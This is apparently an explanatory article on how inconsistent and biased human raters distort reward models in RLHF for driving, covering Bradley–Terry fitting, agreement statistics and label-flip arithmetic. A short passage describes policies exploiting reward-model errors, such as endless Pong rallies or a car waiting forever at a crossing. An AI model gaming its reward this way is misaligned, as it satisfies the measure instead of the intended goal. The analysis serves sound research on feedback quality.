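# Inconsistent and biased human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback for driving and other safety-critical control

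## How does a machine learn to drive from people's comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formula that gives every moment of behaviour a number, and a training algorithm then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The formula is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for driving. A programmer can penalise collisions and reward progress, but hardly anyone could write down how many seconds of delay a smoother stop is worth, or at what distance a car is too close to a cyclist. In RLHF, people instead watch pairs of short recordings and pick the better one in each pair, and a statistical model estimates a reward function from their picks.

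In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the version of the method that most later work follows. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of the machine's interactions with its environment. The method later became famous for its use in language models. The people who supply the judgements are called *raters*. The reward is learned only from their answers, so any flaws in those answers can affect how the car drives.

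### Two clips of a crossing

Suppose a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h while someone waits at the kerb. In clip A the car brakes early and rolls up to the line. In clip B it holds its speed a little longer and then brakes hard. A rater watches both and picks A.

A *state* is the situation at one instant, such as the car's speed, its distance from the line, and where the pedestrian is. An *action* is what the controller does at that instant, such as braking or steering. A *segment* is a run of states and actions lasting a few seconds, and a *clip* is the video of a segment. The *reward* is a number for how good an action is in a given state. The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to pick its actions, and it usually gives each possible action a probability in each state.

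The rater's choice becomes a *preference label*, a database entry that holds both segments and a 1 for the chosen one. Christiano and colleagues also let raters answer "tie", which gives each segment 0.5, or "can't tell", which leaves the pair out of the database.

Next comes the *reward model*, in practice a neural network that takes in a state and an action and puts out a number. Adding up its numbers over a clip gives the clip's partial return. At first these numbers are arbitrary. Fitting them to the labels requires some assumption about how rewards give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

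P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the partial returns of the two clips. Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by exp R(A) gives the second, a logistic curve. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned simulations with human preferences, gives both forms. The second shows that the prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged.

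With a gap of 0, the model predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%.

The fitting itself consists of making a penalty small. The penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single label is

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

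where y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if she chose B, and P is the predicted probability of A. At a gap of 1, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Every label also pushes on the gap, with a strength equal to the probability that the model had given to the other answer: a label for A widens the gap with strength 0.27, a label for B narrows it with strength 0.73. If many raters judged this one pair, the pushes would balance when 73 in 100 had chosen A. Disagreement between raters therefore does real work in the formula. The share of dissenters fixes how much better A is supposed to be.

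Under the formula, the chance of a contrary answer approaches zero as the gap grows, but people occasionally hit the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. The rest of the method is still in use. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the same formula and loss, with raters choosing the more ethically appropriate of two driving trajectories.

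The last step needs no rater. The policy drives in a simulator, the reward model scores each step, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Early braking scores well, so the policy brakes early more often, including at crossings that no rater ever watched. Because the reward model does the scoring, people need to make relatively few comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, and each took three to five seconds. But a mistake in a few thousand answers can also affect millions of the policy's decisions.

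### Raters' taste as driving style

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the whole sequence to a driving task in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and produced controllers that drove in visibly different ways. The state held the car's own speed and acceleration; the speed, acceleration and displacement of up to three vehicles ahead; and the number and average speed of vehicles in each lane. The controller had five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, stay in lane, speed up, and slow down. The team first trained a policy on a hand-written reward that deducted 10 points for a collision and 1 point for a lane change, and added a bonus for speed within the limits.

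The researchers then recorded 6,000 sets of clips of that policy driving. People who liked either conservative or aggressive driving chose between the clips, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each taste. These models were simpler than the Bradley–Terry recipe because they just classified a time series of states as preferred or not preferred. The researchers then tuned the first policy towards each taste with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. During this step, Wang and colleagues froze the early layers of the policy network so that the tuned versions would keep the basic skill of changing lanes.

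The two groups of raters differed mainly in how close to the vehicle ahead they preferred to change lanes. Aggressive raters preferred less than 40 metres in more than 85% of cases, and conservative raters preferred more than 40 metres in over 90%. Nobody gave the policies this figure, but their driving reflected it. In 1,000 simulated runs per policy on a city road with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the aggressive policy made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres than the starting policy, and the conservative policy made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. The increases were 27.4% and 35.5%, respectively, on a faster road among slower-moving cars.

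This is an early, narrow demonstration. The 40-metre benchmark comes from the raters' own labels, so it measures little more than whether the policy learned their preferences. Wang and colleagues do not report how many raters took part, how far they agreed, or how often the tuned policies crashed. A separate car-following model was there to prevent collisions along the lane, which may have hidden some of the risk of preferring aggressive driving. The researchers left trials on real vehicles to future work.

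In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving from the carmaker Li Auto to tune a planner, the part of a driving system that outputs the path and speed for the next few seconds. They rewarded the planner for staying close to the human driver's path, without using a learned reward model. In one example, the original planner follows behind vulnerable road users, while the tuned one swings into the opposite lane to pass them. Five professional raters compared plans on 199 clips and judged that the tuned planner matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original 75% of the time. That figure includes ties, and the researchers had picked clips on which the original planner missed the style badly, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

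Comparisons are one of three ways in which human judgement enters the training of a driving policy. The second is to use people's scores directly as reward, without fitting a reward model. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a planner for matching paths that raters had scored from 0 to 10 in Waymo's driving dataset, *WOD-E2E* (2025). The third is the takeover, in which a safety driver grabs the wheel. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car with the distance it covered before a takeover as its only reward. Takeovers are hard to interpret. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving While Deployed* that drivers may step in too late or without need, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites recordings of everyday driving in which most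 takeovers only adjusted the car to the driver's wishes.

### Noise and bias

Raters make two kinds of error that need different remedies. *Label noise* is error that varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next. For example, the rater comparing the crossing clips glances at her phone just as the car in clip B brakes, or presses the wrong arrow key, and records B. If she saw the same pair tomorrow, she would record A.

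*Rater bias* is error that leans the same way each time. For example, suppose raters watch a crossing filmed from above, where a parked van stands between the car and a pedestrian. The driver could not see her, but every rater can see her standing still, so the car that keeps its speed looks competent and the car that slows looks timid. Ten thousand more labels from the same camera angle would only strengthen the reward model's preference for the car that keeps its speed. Asking people twice exposes mistakes caused by looking at a phone or pressing the wrong key, but it doesn't expose this bias, because the raters agree.

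Both definitions assume a correct label, and in driving, which label is correct depends on what the labels are for. If a conservative rater prefers long gaps, her labels suit a car that will carry only her but would bias one meant for everyone. Bias can even help. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which the game's own score does not do. The policy trained on their labels beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm. On most of the Atari games, though, human labels did about as well as error-free labels from a program, or slightly worse, and often did about as well as a set of program labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest mistakes, inconsistency between raters and uneven working hours as possible reasons, but do not separate their effects.

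### Where the errors get in

A rater cannot judge what a video leaves out. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on high motor torque from their robot tasks because nobody can see torque in a clip. A driving clip has similar gaps, such as how hard the brakes grip or how wet the road is. The two clips being compared may also begin in different situations, as they generally did in that study, so a rater can mistake an easy stretch of road for good driving. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both clips have the same start, goal and obstacles, and the rater records a reason along with the choice.

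The wording of the question can change what the machine learns. Christiano and colleagues told raters to select the clip in which "better things happen", while people in the *Highway Questions Experiment*, from Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, choose which of two actions they would take if they were the driver. A car that speeds over a crossing through a lucky gap does well on the first question, which is about events, but badly on the second, which is about decisions. Instructions can also change the whole task. For the game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues wrote one instruction to pass as many cars as possible and another to stay level with them. After they made about 1,300 comparisons using the second instruction, the policy learned to drive almost exactly alongside other cars for much of the game. Some instructions mix several aims, which makes the responses harder to interpret.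 In the driving and robot-arm experiments of *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students were to step in if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and an intervention alone does not reveal which reason applied. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists dependence on rater instructions and on the framing of the scene among the reasons to treat preference learning as an emerging research programme.

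Researchers also have to decide how to combine the raters' answers. Wang and colleagues kept their two groups of raters apart. If they had pooled equal numbers of both, a lane change at 30 metres would have drawn about as many votes for as against, the Bradley–Terry gap would have shrunk towards zero, and training would not have pushed the policy towards either distance. Li and colleagues averaged the verdicts of their five raters to reduce individual bias. Averaging does this when the raters' biases offset one another, but it does not reduce a bias that all five share.

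Fitting the reward model adds errors even when the labels are perfect. The sum of rewards over a clip may poorly describe how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares it with alternatives such as regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. The model may also lack inputs that affect people's choices. In the lane-changing study, the state doesn't include the position of a vehicle behind. If a rater rejects a clip because the car cut in front of another vehicle, the network can only fit her choice using other inputs, perhaps the distance ahead. The omission probably had little effect in that simulation, since the other cars were slower, but it would matter on a real motorway.

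Finally, the training algorithm searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true aim. On the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. A car with the same fault might avoid hitting anyone by waiting at the crossing forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that raters should keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues took clips only from the starting policy, and relied on the frozen layers and small updates to keep the tuned policies close to it.

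### What is different about a car

A bad policy in Pong only loses points, but the worst outcomes on the road are severe. They are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from examples. Rowe and colleagues write that rare, safety-critical events dominate the risk of operating a self-driving car but have limited coverage in ordinary driving data. Raters can reduce that coverage further. In the lane-changing study, they tended to avoid labelling clips that showed abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the reward model had the least guidance about the manoeuvres that most needed a low score.

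Danger is also hard to see in a few seconds of video. Christiano and colleagues used clips of at most two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres. A clip that starts 40 metres from the crossing therefore ends 12 metres short of it, possibly before anything has gone wrong, and they told raters to judge only what they had witnessed. Wang and colleagues used clips of five and eight seconds. In the 2017 robot experiments, a longer clip was more useful than a short one but less useful per frame.

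Every action changes the states that come after it. A car that brakes late has less room, so it must brake harder or swerve, and it is soon in a situation that few clips covered, where the learned reward is mostly guesswork. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes training methods in which a human expert takes control and brings the car back to safe states, so that wrong actions do not compound. A small delay can quickly become a serious error. Suppose a car at 50 km/h would stop exactly at the line by braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. If it starts braking half a second later, a difference that a rater could easily miss between two clips, it crosses the line at about 35 km/h.

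## How consistent are people when they compare behaviour?

Two raters who watch the same pair of clips may pick different winners, and one rater who watches the pair twice may pick a different winner the second time. Researchers measure disagreement between raters separately from each rater's own consistency, because raters with opposite tastes can disagree about every pair even if none of them ever changes an answer. A rater who reverses her answer to the same pair has either changed her mind or never had a firm view.

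### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose two raters each mark 95 of the same 100 driving clips as safe and 5 as unsafe, but they never mark the same clip as unsafe. They agree that 90 clips are safe, so their raw agreement is 90%, yet a reward model could learn almost nothing from these labels about which driving is unsafe.

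Cohen's *kappa*, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater marked 95% of clips "safe" and the rest "unsafe" at random, both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of clips and "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these raters agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

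This problem is smaller for comparisons, because the better clip is on the left about as often as on the right. Chance agreement is then 50%, so raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. Neither number measures whether the raters are correct, and raters who share a bias, like those who watched the crossing from above, would have a kappa close to 1.

### Disagreement between raters

Agreement rates for people comparing driving clips are scarce. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public benchmark of crowdworkers' labels on 30 control tasks, covering more than 15 million time steps. Its platform supports the cruise, cut-in and left-turn-cross tasks in the driving simulator SMARTS. Raters comparing two segments can prefer either one or call them equal. Yuan and colleagues warn of general unreliability and confusion among crowdworkers, and they filtered the answers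 twice to reduce noise. Agreement calculated from the finished labels would therefore probably be higher than agreement in the raw answers. Despite any remaining noise, policies trained on the labels performed competitively with policies trained on well-designed reward formulas.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In one driving study, covered in a later section, researchers agreed with one another more than other raters did. Comparing raters with a program cannot replace comparing them with each other, because a mismatch with the program may mean that its reward formula is wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2023) in which experts' labels often differed from synthetic ones.

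The agreement figures that control researchers quote come mostly from studies of language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), a paper on simulated robot control, uses another common figure, 25% disagreement, as evidence that realistic error rates lie between 5% and 38%. It credits that figure to Dubois et al. (2023) and Coste et al. (2024), which are both about language models, so the figure does not come from people comparing robots or cars.

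It is also easy to misread, because a disagreement rate is not an error rate. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two raters agree on 75% of comparisons and make errors independently at the same rate, each labels about 15% of the comparisons wrongly. The true error rate could be much higher if the raters share a bias, and there may be no errors at all if they have different tastes.

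The Bradley–Terry model also predicts substantial disagreement between raters who share one reward function. If clip A's reward is 2 higher than clip B's, each rater picks A 88% of the time, so two raters agree on only 79% of such pairs. Agreement of 73% or 75% is therefore unsurprising under this model.

### How often one person changes an answer

Kidney allocation offers more detailed evidence on how often people reverse their own comparisons. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependants, and past crimes.

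Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions spread over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients to keep participants from recognising the repeated pairs. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover these 404, each of whom saw every repeated pair between six and ten times.

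The six pairs varied in difficulty. In one easy pair, patient B had the advantage on seven facts and patient A only on years of life gained. In one of the hardest, patient A had waited longer (nine years against seven), could work more hours and had no criminal record, but patient B had more dependants (four against two) and would gain more years of life (fifteen against ten).

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were most consistent on the easy pairs. A person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, so someone who answered at random would depart from it only 34% of the time on average over six showings of a pair, or 38% over ten. The 20% average on the least consistent pair is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

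Changes like these also limit how often raters agree with each other. If a rater departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, her answers to the same pair shown twice will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such raters with the same usual answer would also agree 68% of the time. On hard pairs, inconsistent raters could therefore disagree as much as those in the language-model studies did, even if they all held the same opinion.

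Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise because they followed a pattern. People switched more on pairs that were hard for them personally. To judge difficulty, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's other answers and treated a pair as harder when the gap between its two options' scores was smaller. People who weighed more of the facts switched more, and those who took longer to decide switched modestly more.

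The researchers also examined whether people's overall way of deciding had changed. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, used the models to predict 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how closely the predictions matched, using a formula much like kappa. The match weakened slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the one fact that mattered most to them, possibly because of mental fatigue or because they were working out what they thought. Others kept weighing many facts but changed how much each one counted. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person changed, and need to collect people's reasons too.

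The instability also made people harder to predict. For each participant, the researchers trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their way of deciding than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session tended to get worse at predicting answers from later sessions.

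These percentages may not apply to driving. Raters of driving could change their answers more often, because a clip is over in seconds while a table of eight facts stays on the screen. But they could also change them less often, because choosing which patient gets a kidney may be harder than choosing between a smooth stop and an abrupt one. The link between difficulty and switching seems more likely to hold in both settings, since a distraction can more easily change the answer when the two options are close.

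### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some answers may not express a preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, using ratings of language-model prompts and replies. They borrow the term *non-attitude* from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse found in 1964 that, on many policy questions, many people's answers at one time were almost uncorrelated with their answers at another. In the language-model data, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A driving equivalent might be comparing two clips of a car cruising on an empty motorway. The rater has to give an answer even if she has no preference, and the database stores it in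 the same form as a judgement about a near miss.

A *constructed preference* is an opinion that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Similarly, a rater comparing a car that brakes more smoothly with one that leaves more room might choose differently from day to day, depending on whether she notices the braking or the gap.

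To see how common such reversals are, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individuals rated nearly identical items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and in 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The PluriHarms figure is inflated because the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the rating pairs were more than 15 points apart.

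They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. These are interpretations based largely on the content, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what the raters were thinking. For example, they classified every reversal on a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude because they reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting.

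The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but it is unclear how this figure was obtained. The discussion describes the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", whereas the appendix describes a simulation that keeps only the raters below the median for inconsistency, which removes about half of them. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the draws came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The percentage could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts together (28) out of about 150, but the appendix does not show which calculation was used. Some close verdicts would also change between any two small groups of raters.

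The measure of inconsistency is based on how widely a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to that rater's scores in general. A person who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent. This problem also weakens the finding that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower. If that finding is correct, inconsistency is partly a bias towards leniency. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is not yet known whether filtering produces a better reward model.

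### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions and exposure to distressing material shift what raters prefer. They use *state* to mean a rater's current emotions, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting traits such as her background. If many raters work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting content, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

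In a hypothetical example, if 20% of labels came from raters in an altered state, and that state raised their chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, the overall share choosing A would rise by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Raters who resemble one another also supply less independent information. If 1,000 raters were in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

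Drift in raters' preferences during a work session or over longer periods would support the hypothesis, especially if it followed a run of distressing items. Several raters might also shift at the same time when their instructions or workload changed. The drift would have to remain after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and rating rules. Stable preferences under those controls would count against the hypothesis, as would a lack of drift within individual raters' sessions.

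There is no direct evidence so far that strain affects raters' judgements. Strain has been documented among content moderators and people who label harmful material, whose work overlaps with preference rating but is not the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot audit that measures the emotional style of replies from three versions of one language model. It can show whether their measurements work, but not whether a rater's state caused any effect. They predict that strained raters will favour emotionally validating replies, which has no obvious counterpart in driving. A driving study could test whether raters who have just watched a series of crashes become more cautious, or stop reacting to close calls.

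Standard preference datasets seldom allow such a test. They record the two options and the choice, and often the time, but do not always include an identifier for the rater. They usually leave out what the rater saw earlier, how long she had been working and when she took breaks. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the widely used language-model datasets rarely have the same person rate the same item twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item project would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings.

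### What a split vote leaves open

Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer the car that brakes early for the crossing. This could happen for three reasons. Early braking could be plainly better, and the other 20 raters made mistakes. The raters could have different tastes, with 80 liking cautious driving and 20 liking brisk driving. Or the clips could be so similar that each rater only leans towards early braking and would choose it four times in five. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap in scores, about 1.4, in each case. But if raters made mistakes, the labels need to be improved, and if their tastes differ, someone has to decide whose taste the car should follow. If the clips are nearly tied, the labels may need no correction.

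Showing raters the same pair of driving clips again would help to identify a difference in taste, because those who prefer cautious driving and those who prefer brisk driving would mostly repeat their answers. It would not distinguish slips from a near-tie, because raters change their answers in both cases. To tell those apart, especially for ambiguous pairs, researchers need another sign of how close the clips seemed, such as the rater's reasons or an option to call the clips equal.

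## Which labelling errors average out in the reward model?

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some labels that favour the lower-reward clip, and their share determines the fitted reward gap between the two clips. If raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the standard fit converges on the true rewards as labels accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work on this convergence. With 100 labels on a pair whose true gap is 1, the fitted gap is typically off by about 0.2, and with 10,000 labels by about 0.02. Other kinds of error can leave the fitted rewards wrong however many labels the researchers collect.

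### Contrary labels that the model expects

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a large test of this expected noise on language models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, treating its scores as the truth, to label 300,000 pairs of replies. In one version of the data, the higher-scoring reply always won. In the other, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on each version, used each one to score up to 8,192 replies to a new prompt, and looked up the true score of the reply it scored highest.

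With or without noise, the best achievable gain in true score from M labels rose roughly in line with √(log M). That curve explained about 99% of the variation without noise and 95–96% with it. But a curve of the same shape could fit both cases even if noisy labels gave a smaller gain at every M. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out. They also generated the noise with the same formula that the reward models assumed, which is the easiest case.

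No pair appeared twice in the data, so the averaging must happen across pairs. The paper's proof compares every pair of m replies once and scores each reply by its share of wins. Any label may be wrong, but each score averages over m − 1 comparisons, and the expected loss from picking the top scorer instead of the truly best reply shrinks to zero as m grows. For 100 driving clips, this would take 4,950 comparisons, and each clip would appear in 99 of them.

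Near-ties still make learning slower. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on regret, the true reward lost, averaged over states, by taking whichever action the learned reward ranks first. If nothing is known about how clear the preferences are, the limit is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error, so cutting that error a thousandfold lowers the limit only tenfold. With clearer preferences, the power rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best action's chance of winning a comparison is rarely close to 50%. As α approaches 1, a thousandfold cut in the error lowers the limit almost a thousandfold. Clearer preferences help because an error in the learned reward changes the decision only where two actions are close enough for the error to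 reverse their order.

Even at the better rate, the limit falls slowly as labels are added. For a fairly smooth reward (smoothness 2 in the paper's terms) that depends on ten inputs, ten times as many labels lower the limit by about 28% with the clearest preferences and by about 10% without any assumption of clarity. Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons. They made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous, with a winning probability between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous comparisons grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

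The guarantee has conditions that driving data may not meet. It covers choices between single actions, not segments of several seconds. It also assumes that labels follow a known curve such as Bradley–Terry, and that raters compare every pair of actions reasonably often. The raters in the lane-changing study tended to skip clips with possible collisions, which would violate that last condition. Rajaram and colleagues describe proving convergence under noisy labels as an open problem for preference-based reinforcement learning generally.

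### Random flips

Some errors have nothing to do with how close the two clips are. A rater who presses the wrong key does so as easily for a crash as for a near-tie. Suppose that a fraction e of all labels, picked at random, end up reversed, and that raters truly prefer A with probability p. A label for A then arises in two ways: the rater prefers A and the label survives, or she prefers B and the label flips. The share of labels for A is

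p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Labelling errors therefore multiply a clip's lead, p − ½, by 1 − 2e, which shrinks the lead but keeps its sign as long as e is below 50%. Enough labels will still show which clip in a pair is better.

Averaging out random flips can take many extra labels. If 55% of raters prefer A, it takes about 400 labels for that share to be two standard errors above an even split. A flip rate of 20% reduces the 55% to 53%, and the same certainty then takes about 1,100 labels. For near-tied pairs, a flip rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

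More labels do not restore the size of the gap. However bad clip B is, a flip rate of e keeps A's share of the labels at or below 1 − e. The Bradley–Terry gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a pair fitted on its own can never have a gap larger than ln((1 − e)/e), which is ln 4, or 1.39, at a flip rate of 20%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers are right by luck. They built this rate into the prediction formula, which removes the limit on the gap if the assumed rate is correct.

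The ceiling can make a dangerous policy look attractive. In an invented example, suppose the true reward for a fast drive is 1 higher than for a slow drive, and the reward for a slow drive is 6.9 higher than for a crash, so that 999 raters in 1,000 would prefer the slow drive to the crash. If driving fast leads to a crash with probability q, it beats driving slowly on average when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 6.9, or when q is below 1/7.9, about 13%. With 20% of labels flipped and each pair fitted separately, the gaps shrink to 0.57 and 1.38, and driving fast looks better up to a crash risk of 0.57/1.95, about 29%.

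| Flip rate | Labels needed for a near-tie | Largest possible gap | Fast over slow (true gap 1) | Slow over crash (true gap 6.9) | Crash risk at which fast driving breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1 | none | 1.00 | 6.90 | 13% |
| 1% | × 1.04 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4.50 | 18% |
| 5% | × 1.23 | 2.94 | 0.89 | 2.93 | 23% |
| 10% | × 1.56 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 2.19 | 26% |
| 20% | × 2.78 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 29% |
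| 30% | × 6.25 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 31% |

The first few per cent of flipped labels cause most of the damage. A 5% flip rate hardly changes the reward difference between near-tied clips, but it removes more than half of the crash penalty.

Even without flips, a break-even risk of 13% is far too high for a real road, because comparisons reveal little about how severe a crash is. With a gap of 20, only about one label in 500 million would favour the crash, so no realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 40. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that Bradley–Terry predictions become increasingly sensitive as the probabilities behind them approach 0 or 1. In one of its examples, adapted here to driving, raters prefer a slow pass to a collision 99.99% of the time and a close pass to a collision 98% of the time. The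 model then predicts that they would prefer the slow pass to the close one 99.5% of the time. If it had learned 98.01% instead of 99.99% for the first comparison, it would predict an even split.

### Which pairs the raters see

The 29% comes from fitting each pair separately. A reward model has to fit all pairs with one set of scores, and flipped labels may make an exact fit impossible. Suppose raters also compare the fast drive directly with the crash. The true gap is 7.9, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces the fitted gap to about 1.38. The other two fitted gaps add up to 1.95, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best compromise has gaps of 0.43 and 1.18 for those other two pairs, and fast driving breaks even at a crash risk of 26%.

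A different choice of pairs can remove the distortion. If the researchers add near misses and light scrapes between the fast drive and the crash, and raters compare only neighbouring clips with a true gap of 0.5 between them, a flip rate of 20% shrinks each gap to about 0.30. The whole scale shrinks in proportion, so the break-even risk stays at 13%. More generally, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

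People probably also make fewer mistakes on obvious crashes than a uniform flip rate implies. In the kidney-allocation study, participants were most consistent on the easy pairs. If raters reversed 20% of the speed comparisons but only 1% of the crash comparisons, the separately fitted gaps would be 0.57 and 4.50, and fast driving would break even at 11%, making the car slightly too cautious. We therefore can't tell from a dataset's average flip rate whether the learned reward will make the car too bold or too cautious. Errors on the most dangerous clips matter most, and some of those clips are dangerous because the hazard is hard to see.

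### Errors that raters share

Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate when most people see the hazard, but less accurate when most people miss it. Suppose a cyclist is half hidden behind a parked van, and each rater has a 30% chance of spotting her. Raters who see her prefer the car that slows down, and the others prefer the car that keeps its speed. A majority of five raters chooses correctly 16% of the time, but a majority of 25 does so only about 2% of the time. If each rater had a 70% chance of spotting her, the same increase would raise the majority's accuracy from 84% to 98%.

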